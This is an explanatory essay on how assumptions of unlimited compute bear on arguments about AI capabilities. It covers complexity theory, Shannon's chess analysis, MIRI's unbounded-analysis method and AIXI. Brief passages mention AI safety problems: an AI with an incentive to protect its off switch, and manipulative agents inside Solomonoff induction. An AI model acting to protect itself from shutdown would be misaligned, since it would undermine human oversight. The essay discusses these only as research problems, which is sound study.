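# Unlimited-resource thought experiments and practical limits in reasoning about AI capabilities

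## Possible in principle and possible in practice

Arguments about what artificial intelligence (AI) can do often suppose a machine with unlimited computing power, or a simulation that follows part of the world particle by particle. Critics answer that real machines have finite time, memory, energy and data, so conclusions that ignore those limits may not apply to them.

Many arguments assume unlimited resources. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a perfect chess player whose calculations no computer could finish, and others have imagined copying a brain by computing the motion of its atoms. Whether such an argument is sound depends mostly on which limit it drops and what it then concludes. Checking this takes a few tools, most of them from computer science and one from the philosophy of physics.

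### Which resource is free?

"Unlimited computing power" usually means unlimited calculation. Engineers count calculation in FLOP (floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps) and call the amount available or used "compute". But a computer also needs memory and energy, and a system that investigates the world needs data and often time for experiments. Someone making an argument can remove the limit on one of these resources and keep the rest, or remove several limits at once without saying so.

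With enough memory, a program could pass the Turing test while doing almost no calculation. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, starts from this test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell a program from a person. If no judge ever needs more than 10²⁰ bits of conversation to decide, a program could pass by looking up its replies in a table that lists every possible conversation up to that length, with a suitable next reply beside each. The table is finite, so no theorem about what computers can compute in principle rules it out, but it is far too large to fit inside the observed universe.

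Erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 joules of energy, where k is the Boltzmann constant and T is the temperature. *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015) includes this minimum, called Landauer's limit, among several physical bounds on computation. At room temperature the limit is only about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, but the total becomes large when multiplied by the number of steps that some of these thought experiments need.

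Physics also limits speed and memory. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram computer limited only by the laws of physics could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second on about 10³¹ bits. He applied the same kind of reasoning to the whole universe in *Computational capacity of the universe*. By his figures, as quoted in *Ultimate Intelligence Part II*, the universe may have performed no more than 10¹²⁰ operations on 10⁹⁰ bits so far. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *Unphysically large finite computer*, guesses that clever engineers might get 10¹⁰⁰ computations out of the universe. Some thought experiments exceed even these very generous limits.

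Data are a separate constraint from compute, because calculation does not produce observations. In *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment*, the alignment researcher johnswentworth (2020) treats both as plentiful because both are growing fast. With enough of both, he argues, we basically know how to get the best possible predictions from a given data set. This assumes that the data set already exists, and he adds that clients rarely arrive with the data they need.

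Thought experiments make it easy to forget that real experiments take time. Time is central to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster. He claims that people are not on course to solve the problems on the list in time, on the first try that counts, though he doesn't claim that any of them would be beyond human science given a hundred years and unlimited retries.

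### Four meanings of "could"

"AI could do X" may mean that X involves no contradiction, that X also breaks no law of physics, that someone could get the resources to do X, or that someone has already done it. Here "possible in principle" means that neither logic nor physics rules X out, however many resources it would take. "Feasible" means that someone could do X with the time, hardware, energy, data and money they could actually have.

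Many 400-digit numbers have prime factors that nobody knows. Trial division, which tests candidate divisors up to a number's square root, is certain to find them, so factoring these numbers is logically possible. But it would take up to about 10²⁰⁰ divisions per number, which is 10⁸⁰ times Lloyd's 10¹²⁰ operations, so physics rules out the method.

The factorisation looks possible in principle. Shor's algorithm, designed for a quantum computer, needs far fewer steps, and as far as anyone knows, nothing in physics forbids a quantum computer large enough to run it. But the factorisation isn't feasible at present. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, nobody is likely to find the factors of some numbers of about this length with any combination of current machines and algorithms.

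People confuse these meanings in both directions. Some enthusiasts show that a method exists and then talk as if someone could run it. Aaronson suspects that many critics who call AI metaphysically impossible really consider it impossible only in practice, and have not carried the thought experiment far enough to notice the difference.

### How cost grows with size

In *Universality, Invariance, and the Foundations of Computational Complexity*, Cuffaro distinguishes computability theory, which studies what machines can compute in principle, from complexity theory, which studies practical limits. Complexity theorists ask how the number of steps a method takes grows with the size n of the problem, where n might count digits, cities on a route or pieces of a puzzle. They generally call a method efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ (polynomial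 growth), and inefficient if it grows like 2ⁿ (exponential growth).

Suppose someone replaces a computer with one a million times faster. If solving a problem of size n takes n³ steps, the largest n solvable in a given time goes up a hundredfold, because 100³ is a million. If it takes 2ⁿ steps, the largest solvable n goes up by only about 20, whatever the old limit was, because each extra unit of n doubles the work and a million is about 2²⁰.

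The table gives the largest n that fits within each of three limits on the number of steps: a trillion, a million times that, and Lloyd's figure for the universe.

| Cost in steps | Example | 10¹² steps | 10¹⁸ steps | 10¹²⁰ steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n³ | a typical efficient method | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10⁴⁰ |
| 2ⁿ | trying every true/false setting of n variables | 39 | 59 | 398 |
| n! | trying every route through n cities | 14 | 19 | 80 |
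| n² · 2ⁿ | a cleverer method for the same routes | 30 | 48 | 381 |

In the two rows about routes, the slow computer handles 30 cities with the cleverer method, which Richard Bellman found in 1962, while the computer that is a million times faster handles 19 with the naive method. Someone who assumes faster hardware but the same algorithm can therefore miss the larger effect of a better algorithm, and so can someone who argues that AI must fail because the hardware won't arrive.

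Some problems are undecidable, meaning that no program gives the right answer for every input, however long it runs. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will ever stop on a given input. No single method works for all cases, though it is easy to see that many particular programs stop.

Kurt Gödel pointed out in 1956 that limiting the length of the proof can make an undecidable problem decidable. No program can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof in a given formal system. But a computer can decide whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols by checking all 2ⁿ strings, though this method is intractable. Aaronson remarks that with n = 1000, the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before the search ends.

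The term "NP-hard" causes the most confusion. NP is the class of problems whose solutions anyone can check quickly, as with a finished sudoku. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, in the sense that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for all of them. This does not mean that solving it takes 2ⁿ steps. Nobody has proved that fast methods for NP-hard problems don't exist. Whether they do is the P versus NP question, where P is the class of problems with polynomial-time methods.

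Whether P equals NP was still an open question in late November 2026, when RMF24 reported in *AI i P kontra NP. Stawką bezpieczeństwo szyfrowania na świecie* that most computer scientists expect P ≠ NP. That would mean some NP problems have no fast solution method. Root.cz reported in *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, on 23 November. Even if correct, the proofs would not settle P versus NP, and there was no public record yet of a full independent review by human mathematicians.

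Twyman's *Another AI Breakthrough* relays a claim that an AI system has found a method for 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem, whose running time grows much more slowly than specialists had assumed possible. The post relies on a chatbot's explanation and describes the result as under review, so the claim deserves little weight for now. Still, arguments that assume no fast method exists usually rely on a conjecture.

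Even if P ≠ NP were proved, NP-hard problems would not necessarily be impossible to solve in practice. Theorists normally measure a method by its worst case, the most steps it needs on any input of size n. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives examples where this measure can be a poor guide to practical difficulty. Known methods for satisfiability, the general problem that includes 3-SAT, take exponential time on the worst inputs but polynomial time on large classes of inputs that people care about.

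Other problems become easy once the user accepts a slightly worse answer. Finding the smallest set of points that touches every link in a network is NP-hard, but a simple fast method always finds a set at most twice that size. A method can also run in polynomial time and still be too slow to ever use, such as one that takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ · n steps.

These results also describe growth as n increases without limit, so they don't establish how hard a problem of one fixed size is. For example, known methods for finding out who wins at chess on an n × n board take exponentially longer as n grows, but this doesn't settle how hard it is to play well on the standard 8 × 8 board.

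### What follows from dropping a limit

Relaxation means dropping a constraint from a problem to see what one can conclude without it. Let S(B) be the set of tasks that some machine can do within resources B. Adding resources never makes a task impossible, so if B ≤ B′, then S(B) is contained in S(B′).

If no machine could do a task with unlimited resources, none can do it with limited ones, but a task that some machine could do with unlimited resources may still be infeasible. Yudkowsky makes both points in *Unbounded analysis*. He calls a procedure that would work with unlimited computing power an unbounded solution, and one that works on a real computer a bounded solution. Shannon's perfect chess player is an unbounded solution.

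If someone shows that even a machine with unlimited resources couldn't do a task, it follows that faster chips won't help, and there is no need to estimate the resources required. Showing that an unlimited machine could do the task establishes only that it is possible in principle. To argue that a superintelligence (a hypothetical system far better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks) could do it, one also needs a method and an estimate of the resources that method would use. A task that can be done with few resources can also be done with more, but a failure with few resources doesn't show whether more would be enough.

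A weaker and more common version of the impossibility argument is that nobody *knows* how to do the task, even with unlimited resources. johnswentworth uses it to find the hard parts of a problem. He cautions that a problem isn't necessarily hard just because one algorithm runs into trouble on an infinite computer, since another may work. Removing resource limits can never make a problem harder, so if it seems to, someone has made a mistake.

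This reply only partly answers a worry raised by John_Maxwell, a commenter on his post. Some failures don't occur in any existing algorithm and appear, in theory, only as data and compute go to infinity. John_Maxwell asked whether all algorithms are heading toward these failures or whether the failures are specific to one infinite construction.

### When the limit differs from everything on the way to it

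In *Approximation and Idealization*, the philosopher of science John Norton (2012) distinguishes two things that scientists often conflate. An approximation is an inexact description of the system being studied. An idealisation is another system, real or fictitious, some of whose properties inexactly describe the first. For a stone that has just begun to fall through thin air, "its speed is gt" (where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time since its release) is an approximation, while a stone falling in a vacuum is an idealisation.

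Moving from the description to the new system causes no problems in the stone example, but it can go wrong with infinite limits. Norton shows how with three shapes, each of which starts as a sphere of radius 1.

Stretching a sphere of radius 1 can produce a capsule, a cylinder of length a with a half-sphere at each end. The capsule's surface area is 2πa + 4π and its volume is πa + 4π/3, so the ratio of surface area to volume tends to 2 as a grows. The infinite cylinder also has a ratio of 2, so in this case it is a good guide to very long capsules.

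As a sphere of radius r grows, its ratio of surface area to volume, 3/r, tends to 0. But there is no infinite sphere with a ratio of 0, because its surface would have to be infinitely far from its centre, and every point in space is a finite distance from the centre.

Stretching the sphere evenly in one direction produces an ellipsoid of half-length a. For large a, its surface area approaches π²a and its volume is 4πa/3, so the ratio of area to volume tends to 3π/4, about 2.36. The ellipsoids also approach the infinite cylinder, but the cylinder's ratio is 2. The limits differ because the ellipsoid's taper stretches along with the rest of the shape, whereas the capsule's rounded ends become a negligible part of it. Using the infinite cylinder's ratio for a long ellipsoid would therefore give an error of about 15 per cent, and making the ellipsoid longer would not remove the error.

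The same thing happens in physics, sometimes with worse results. A finite chain of masses joined by springs conserves energy and stays at rest if nothing disturbs it, but an infinite chain obeying the same equations can start moving by itself. Norton concludes that when finite and infinite systems behave differently, we should rely on the finite ones. When they behave the same way, he says, the infinite system adds nothing to what we already know from the trend among finite systems.

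Not everyone accepts this for physics, though the geometry is not in dispute. The physicist Leo Kadanoff held that a phase transition, such as boiling, requires an infinite system. *Infinite Idealizations in Science*, by Fletcher, Palacios and colleagues, surveys the continuing debate.

Larger finite computers can determine whether more programs eventually halt, but none can do so for every program. A machine that completed infinitely many steps could, by running any program and checking whether it ever stopped. Such a machine is a hypercomputer, which Arbital's *Hypercomputer* defines as an imaginary device for answering questions that arbitrarily large finite computers cannot.

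"Unlimited computing power" can mean two different things. Shannon's chess player needs an enormous but finite computer, while Solomonoff induction needs a hypercomputer. Solomonoff induction is an ideal of prediction that weighs every program that could have produced the data and favours short ones. Yudkowsky regards the two machines as equivalent for practical purposes, since neither will ever exist, but he grants that reformulating a problem for a finite machine can avoid some mathematical pitfalls of the infinite case.

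Even a well-behaved limit matters in practice only if real systems can get close to it. The capsule's ratio comes within one per cent of 2 once its cylinder is about 66 times as long as its radius. Physicists can use infinite limits because an ordinary object has something like 10²³ components, which is enough to bring it very close to the limit. An exhaustive search through 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities succeeds on every large enough computer, but by Lloyd's count the universe could have checked only about 2³⁹⁸ of them by now.

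## Chess and the method of first assuming unlimited computing power

People who defend reasoning about computers with unlimited power often cite chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how such a computer could play perfectly, and in 1997 a real computer beat the world champion. The defenders argue that engineers could not have built the 1997 computer without the ideas behind Shannon's, and that other problems in AI also need to be solved first on the assumption of unlimited computing power.

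### Why Poe thought no machine could play

In the 1830s the showman Johann Maelzel exhibited the Turk, a mechanical figure that appeared to play chess by clockwork. In an unsigned 1836 essay for the Southern Literary Messenger, Edgar Allan Poe correctly concluded that a man was hiding inside. He based this partly on having observed that the Turk's shoulder stirred about two seconds before its arm moved, and that if the opponent took back his move at that moment, the arm stayed still. But Poe also argued that no machine could play chess.

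Poe compared the Turk with Charles Babbage's calculating machine. Each step in arithmetic follows necessarily from the one before, so gears can carry it out. But a chess opponent is free to choose, so no move necessarily follows from any other, and Poe concluded that only a mind could play. The website History of Information identifies Babbage's machine as his first Difference Engine, which could compute only short mathematical tables, so Poe had little evidence to the contrary. He wrongly assumed that a machine would have to know which move the opponent will make. It can instead calculate a reply to every move the opponent might make, and that calculation is as determinate as arithmetic.

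Poe also noted that the Turk sometimes lost. He wrote that a pure machine "would always win", since a machine that wins every game is in principle no harder to make than one that wins a single game. He was nearly right about the principle, because the procedure for perfect play is short and simple. But he drew a conclusion about what an inventor would have built without considering how much computation that procedure requires.

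### Perfect play and its price

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) called Poe's inference from the lost games a non sequitur and then supplied the idea that Poe lacked. Chess involves no chance after the players draw colours, and both players can see the whole position, so in every position either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each can force at least a draw. A machine could find out which by following every legal move and every reply to the end of the game, then working backward. The search is finite because a game is drawn after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Shannon put the longest possible game at 6,350 moves.

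A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 10³ possibilities. Over a typical game of 40 moves a side, that makes 10¹²⁰ variations. Shannon wrote that a machine checking one variation per microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. The division actually gives about 3 × 10¹⁰⁶ years, so his figure was a very safe lower bound. Hsu (2025), in *Shannon’s 1950 chess paper*, a set of university lecture notes, estimates that machines are now about 10⁸ times faster than the one Shannon imagined, which he says is still not fast enough. At that speed, choosing the first move would take about 3 × 10⁹⁸ years.

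These figures apply to only one method of playing perfect chess. Shannon also mentioned a "dictionary" listing the right move for every position. He estimated that there are about 10⁴³ positions, far fewer than the number of games, because different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. A table of that size would fit easily within the 10⁹⁰ bits that, by Lloyd's calculation, the universe can store, so physics doesn't obviously rule out perfect chess. But nobody could build the table, and Shannon dismissed it as equally impractical.

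Some games take much less computation to play perfectly. In Nim, players take turns removing matches from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one above another, and every column contains an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against perfect play. Piles of 1, 2 and 3, for example, are a losing position because they become 01, 10 and 11, with two ones in each column. A machine that applies this rule needs no search, and Westinghouse exhibited one at a World's Fair. Shannon thought nobody would ever find such a simple method for chess, because its rules are so arbitrary and complicated.

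### Searching part of the tree

He therefore set the more modest goal of a machine that plays about as well as a good human. It would look a few moves ahead and estimate how good each resulting position was. He proposed making this estimate with an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position from White's point of view. Each queen counts 9, each rook 5, each bishop or knight 3 and each pawn 1, with Black's pieces subtracted. Each weak pawn subtracts half a point, and each available move adds a tenth of a point. The king counts 200, so that losing it outweighs everything else.

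The program combines these scores by a procedure called minimax. In Shannon's small example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, giving nine positions to score. Black will pick the reply with the lowest score. The lowest scores are +1 after White's first move, −7 after the second and −6 after the third, so White should play the first. To look further ahead, the program starts from the last positions in its search and works back, taking the minimum score wherever Black chooses and the maximum wherever White does.

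The program can choose the right move without scoring all nine positions. Suppose it has already found that White's first move guarantees +1, and the first reply it examines to the second move scores −7. It can then drop the second move, because Black would choose a different reply only if that were even worse for White. If the same thing happens with the third move, the program scores only 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 positions and still chooses the same move as the full search.

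This shortcut is called alpha-beta pruning. With b options at each turn, a full search d turns deep scores b<sup>d</sup> positions. At best, pruning reduces this to roughly b<sup>d/2</sup>, which requires the program to examine the strongest moves first, and with the worst ordering it saves nothing.

For a search three moves deep on each side, b is 30 and d is 6. The full search scores 729 million positions and the best pruned search about 54,000. At a microsecond per position, the full search takes 12 minutes and the pruned search a twentieth of a second. In 12 minutes, the pruned search could look about 11 turns ahead instead of 6. Hsu's hundred-million-fold increase in speed would also take a full search to about 11 turns. Neither pruning nor that increase in speed is nearly enough for perfect play. Pruning would cut 10¹²⁰ variations to about 10⁶⁰, which would still take more than 10⁴⁶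 years.

Shannon's paper explains why a fixed-depth search plays badly, although it doesn't contain alpha-beta pruning. If the program stops searching just after White captures a queen, it counts White as a queen ahead even though Black is about to recapture. Shannon proposed continuing each line until the position was quiet, and looking only at moves that seemed worth exploring. He cited an experiment by Adriaan de Groot in which a chess master, thinking aloud, considered just 44 positions before choosing a move.

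In 1997, 47 years after Shannon's paper, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It searched only part of the full tree of games, using several ideas developed since 1950, including alpha-beta pruning.

### The methodology of unbounded analysis

Yudkowsky argues that if someone can't say what program they would run on an unlimited computer, they are confused about what work the program has to do. Poe had no notion of a search tree, and faster gears would not have given him one. Seeing Deep Blue's code would not have helped him much either, because the basic idea is hard to find among so much engineering. Yudkowsky therefore recommends looking for an unbounded solution first, and calls this the methodology of unbounded analysis.

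The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, built a research programme around the idea. Its post *MIRI's Approach* (2015) poses the problem of how to program an imaginary computer the size of Jupiter, connected to robotic factories, to pursue the simple goal of filling the universe with as much diamond as possible.

If an indestructible box showed the computer pictures, asked questions about them and scored the answers, the computer's program would be easy to describe. It would try every possible program up to some size as an explanation of the box, discard those that didn't match what it had seen, and choose the actions that the remaining programs predicted would score well. The computer could run these programs and read off the predicted scores without understanding the programs. This method is roughly a finite version of AIXI,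 an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter defined.

However, nothing in the world outputs a score for diamond. The computer would have to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world and count the bonds between them. It would also have to keep track of diamond after learning that atoms consist of smaller particles. In 2015 MIRI knew of no way to write such a program, even for a computer the size of Jupiter. The method aims for results like this, which show that a difficulty comes from something other than a lack of computing power.

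### How the method goes wrong

Yudkowsky concedes that the method can fail in several ways, most obviously because nobody can run the code. Programmers usually discover that an idea is wrong when the program doesn't work as expected, but someone working on paper for an imaginary computer can go on making the same mistake for years.

Yudkowsky also describes a philosopher who writes a precise-looking paper about a chess program that knows the "ideal goodness" of each move. The philosopher gives this quantity a Greek letter but never explains how to compute it. A programmer who tried to implement the program would write the code for displaying the board and entering moves, and fill in random numbers for goodness, before eventually noticing the omission. Yudkowsky thinks one can learn to catch this sooner by trying to outline the program on a whiteboard and noticing which parts can't be written.

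Sometimes the idealised problem leaves out what made the original hard. Suppose an AI system wants to build a successor that shares its goals, and needs to check that the successor will behave well. If the first system had unlimited computing power and the successor did not, it could simulate the successor exactly, see everything it would do, and approve it or not. But a system must be bigger than anything it simulates exactly, so it could approve only successors weaker than itself. This leaves open the more interesting question of how it could trust a stronger one.

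Yudkowsky responds to the complaint by adding a requirement that the system be able to approve a successor without knowing exactly what the successor will do. He then considers a system that proves theorems about its successor, with no limit on how long it can search for a proof. This is still wildly unrealistic, but nobody had a satisfactory solution. He takes that as a sign that the harder version of the problem exposes some real confusion, but admits that the trouble may come from the use of formal logic and may not affect systems that reason with probabilities.

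A formula can also include the hard part of a problem without solving it. Theorists can specify an unlimited agent that sits behind a perfect barrier and exchanges only observations and actions with the world. A real machine has no such barrier and could drop an anvil on its own processor. A theorist might account for this by adding a term R for the expected value of all effects on the machine's own hardware. But without a way to compute R, the formula no longer describes a program that an unlimited computer could run. In Yudkowsky's experience, when a paper is very easy to write, that is often a sign that something like this has happened.

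An experiment that MIRI describes shows how hard it can be to know what an idealisation has left out. In 2002 Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator on a circuit board. One design didn't oscillate itself, but used the board's tracks as a radio antenna and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. A simulation that included only the features the designers thought relevant would not have shown this. MIRI uses the experiment to argue that testing can't replace understanding, but it is at least as strong an argument against relying on a simplified model.

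### Finding the hard part

In 2020, johnswentworth argued for treating compute and data as plentiful, mainly as a way to decide where to focus effort. Someone planning to drive from New York to Los Angeles thinks about which roads to take and ignores petrol stations, because there are plenty. In an electric car, the charging points might determine the whole route. He thinks compute and data are like the petrol stations. He therefore argues that people looking for the hard parts of making AI do what people want should assume it can already predict as well as the data allow, and ask what would still go wrong.

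This is sensible advice for choosing a research problem, provided that the resources really will be plentiful. It is less useful for judging what a particular system can do next year, because compute and data may be what limit it.

Donald Hobson, replying to the post, gave a different reason for starting with infinite compute. He wanted to know which parts of a problem one could solve without first solving the others. He also expected most good finite algorithms to approach some tidy infinite algorithm as their resources grew. Infinite algorithms are often easier to find, so one can find one first and then look for ways to approximate it. Brute-force search, for instance, is simpler than training a neural network by adjusting millions of numbers a little at a time.

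Minimax fits this description well, because Shannon's limited search is the full search cut short. His evaluation function does not fit it. A perfect player needs only three scores, for win, draw and loss. Shannon imagined two such players studying the board for a moment, after which one resigns or they agree to a draw. To them, any winning position is as good as checkmate on the next move. A player who makes mistakes needs to know how difficult a win is, and the three scores don't distinguish easy wins from difficult ones. Shannon based the formula for his evaluation function on the maxims of human players.

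So the unbounded solution supplied about half of the practical one. The rest was a way to cope with limited foresight, which the unbounded solution did not need because it assumed unlimited foresight.

John_Maxwell gave the "malign universal prior" as an example of a failure that may appear only with unlimited computing power. This is the idea that Solomonoff induction would give some weight to programs containing agents that try to manipulate its predictions, because it weighs every possible program. By johnswentworth's reasoning, the problem was always easy if a designer can avoid it simply by not using Solomonoff induction.

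### What outside reviewers made of it

In 2016 the funder Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's research in this style. MIRI submitted five recent results, four of them about assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics took part in the reviews. Open Philanthropy described the total output as about what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years.

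Open Philanthropy's advisers largely agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data. That objection is stronger ten years later because deep learning is still the leading approach. Open Philanthropy was much less sure of its overall verdict. Few people were clearly qualified to judge the research, and Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic about it.

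Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, had spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. He published his own assessment in 2017 but said he didn't consider it the final word. A reader's comment in *Daniel Dewey on MIRI’s Highly Reliable Agent Design Work* quotes a blog post from the same year, which defended the research because it rested on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. That is a reason to fund some of it, however likely it is to succeed. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy raised the funding to $3.75 million over three years and mentioned its earlier doubts.

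The most specific criticisms concerned computing power. One reviewer objected that an algorithm in the papers works through all possible proofs, so its running time grows exponentially and would become impractical before it produced reasonable probabilities. Soares (2016), replying for MIRI in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, said that nobody intended to run the algorithm. He argued that because the existing ideals of reasoning were uncomputable, an algorithm that a computer could run at all, even in doubly exponential time, was progress.

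Another reviewer pointed out that a guarantee about the long run permits bad behaviour in the short run. The method could assign certainty to something it hadn't proved, as long as it would correct the mistake given more compute, and that might be dangerous when compute is limited. Soares answered that the aim was to fill basic gaps in the understanding of good reasoning, not to reach perfection. This explains why MIRI wanted the result but doesn't answer the objection. A real system always has finite compute, and the guarantee doesn't limit how wrong the system can be when that compute runs out.

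Another reviewer expected real AI systems to rely on rules of thumb, in which case paradoxes about systems proving things about themselves wouldn't matter. Soares replied that if a rule of thumb approximates something that wouldn't work, the approximation probably won't work well either. That may often be true, but it isn't always, since in Norton's example of the springs the problem arises only in the infinite chain. Soares himself notes that humans manage to trust their own reasoning most of the time.

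He thought the deeper disagreement was about how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and whether basic research could change which kind of AI arrives first. The chess example can't settle either question. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) still counted this research among the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety.

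### How far the chess case carries over

Shannon chose chess partly because it is well defined. The rules state every legal move, checkmate is an unambiguous goal, and the players can see the whole board. Once he had the idea of searching the game tree, the only remaining problem was the amount of computation it required. The diamond problem, however, lacks even a definition of the goal that a computer could use, and in many practical tasks some of the relevant information is hidden.

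People can also sometimes build a working machine before they have a general theory. In 1914 Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built a device that played the ending of king and rook against king. It followed explicit rules for that one ending and forced checkmate however its human opponent defended. The device preceded Shannon's paper by 36 years and refuted Poe's claim that no machine could choose its moves in reply to an opponent who moved freely.

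Deep learning is a larger exception. MIRI acknowledged in 2015 that researchers were improving neural networks by trial and error, without a theory of why they worked so well. It argued that this is a dangerous way to build a very powerful system, which may be true. But people may train a system to do a task without knowing how the system works, so our inability to program the task even with unlimited computing power is weak evidence that AI won't do it soon.

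The unbounded solution established that playing chess is a mechanical task, which was worth knowing when an intelligent observer had claimed to prove the opposite. But a reader in 1950 could not have used the figure of 10¹²⁰ variations to predict whether a machine would beat the world champion in 5 years, 47 or 500, because the answer depended on pruning, evaluation and hardware, none of which appears in the perfect player. Shannon's own sense of timing was uneven. He thought a machine with his improvements would play a fairly strong game at about human speed, but he also listed machines that translate between languages among the possible developments of "the immediate future", and good machine translation took decades.

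In a note that Soares reproduces, Yudkowsky describes the order in which he expects safety research to proceed, but he doesn't claim that the method gives dates. His example is the problem of building an AI system that has an off switch and no incentive to protect or press it. Researchers first have to recognise this as an open problem, then solve it assuming unlimited computing power, and only "much later" find a version that works with the machine learning techniques in use by then.

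The computing power needed to solve chess perfectly turned out to be a poor guide to the computing power needed to play it well. Computers beat the best human players without determining whether the starting position is a win or a draw, which no computer can yet do.

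## AIXI, an agent defined for a computer that cannot exist

Shannon's perfect player can play only chess, because the rules are built into its program. Marcus Hutter's AIXI starts without knowing any rules and has to learn them by acting. No finite computer, however large, can run it exactly.

Hutter (2003) points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that unlimited computing power would not by itself solve the problem of AI. It would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car, because nobody has stated exactly what problem a driver solves. He offers AIXI as a precise statement of the general problem and argues that no unbiased agent could be more intelligent than AIXI. Others have used AIXI to predict how advanced AI would behave, which is much riskier.

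### Predicting with every program

AIXI makes its predictions by a version of Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s. Imagine feeding a general-purpose computer a program chosen by tossing a coin for each bit. Any particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>. The Solomonoff prior of some data x is the probability that the computer's output begins with x:

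M(x) = Σ 2<sup>−ℓ(p)</sup>, summed over every program p whose output begins with x

Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so short explanations count for more than long ones. The probability that the next symbol is 0 is the prior of the data so far followed by a 0, divided by the prior of the data so far.

Suppose the data are 010101 and only two programs reproduce them. A 10-bit program prints 01 for ever, and a 14-bit program prints 01 three times and then only ones. The shorter program has 2⁴ = 16 times as much weight, so the next symbol is 0 with probability 16/17, or about 94 per cent.

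These predictions improve quickly. At each step, the method's error is the probability it gave to the wrong symbols. If a program of K bits generates the data, the squares of these errors add up to at most about 0.35K over the whole infinite sequence. For a 1,000-bit program, the method therefore gives the correct symbol a probability below one half fewer than 1,400 times, however long it runs.

The theorem takes into account the number of observations but not the amount of calculation. Hutter considers separating the two one of his main insights, and illustrates it with RSA, an encryption system that anyone could break by factoring a large public number. A short program can do this by trial division, so AIXI needs very little information to learn to decrypt the messages, even though no real computer could finish running the program.

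### Choosing an action

An agent also has to act. In each round AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. Like MIRI's program for the indestructible box, it treats programs as hypotheses and drops those that conflict with its history, but it considers programs of every length and gives the shorter ones more weight. It then chooses the action a<sub>k</sub> that leads to the highest expected total reward up to a final round m:

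a<sub>k</sub> = arg max<sub>a<sub>k</sub></sub> Σ<sub>e<sub>k</sub></sub> … max<sub>a<sub>m</sub></sub> Σ<sub>e<sub>m</sub></sub> (r<sub>k</sub> + … + r<sub>m</sub>) · Σ<sub>q</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>

Here e is what the agent receives in a round, r is the reward included in e, and q ranges over the programs that would produce those inputs in response to the agent's actions. Like Shannon's minimax, the formula works backward from the last round, but it averages over the environment's possible responses instead of assuming the worst one.

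For a small example, take a box with two buttons, L and R, and suppose that only four programs could describe it.

| Program | Length | Weight | L pays | R pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 8/32 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 bits | 4/32 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 4 bits | 2/32 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1 | 0, and the box never pays again |

Someone demonstrates the box by pressing L, and it pays 1. That eliminates A. The remaining weights are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, so B has probability 4/7, C has 2/7 and D has 1/7.

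If the agent has one press left, L yields 1 for certain and R yields 3 × 2/7 = 6/7 on average, so the agent presses L.

With two presses left, pressing L twice earns 2 points. Pressing R first earns 6 points in total if C is true, because the agent will press R again. If B is true, R earns nothing and the agent goes back to L for 1 point. If D is true, the agent gets nothing. The average for pressing R first is (2 × 6 + 4 × 1) / 7 = 16/7, or about 2.3 points, so the agent tries R. It explores because the information is worth more than the point it risks, even though nobody programmed it to be curious.

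### What a computable version costs

AIXI is uncomputable because it has to consider every possible program. A program that has printed nothing for a billion steps might still print the right symbol later, or it might run forever, and deciding which would require solving the halting problem. As a computer runs more programs for longer, its estimate of the Solomonoff prior rises toward the true value, but there is no way to compute how close the estimate is.

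Some uncomputable quantities are still useful as ideals because a computer can produce a series of answers that eventually settles on the right one. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) argue that an ideal agent must meet this condition, called limit computability, to guide practical research, and they show that AIXI as originally defined does not meet it. One reason is that two actions may have exactly equal values, and no amount of calculation can confirm the tie. The other is that, for an agent with no final round, the original definition counts only futures in which the environment never stops. Leike and Hutter avoid both problems by changing the definition of value and accepting any action within a small margin ε of the best. Finite machines approach this modified agent, so it avoids the mismatch that Norton found in some infinite limits, though nobody knows in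 advance how long the approach takes.

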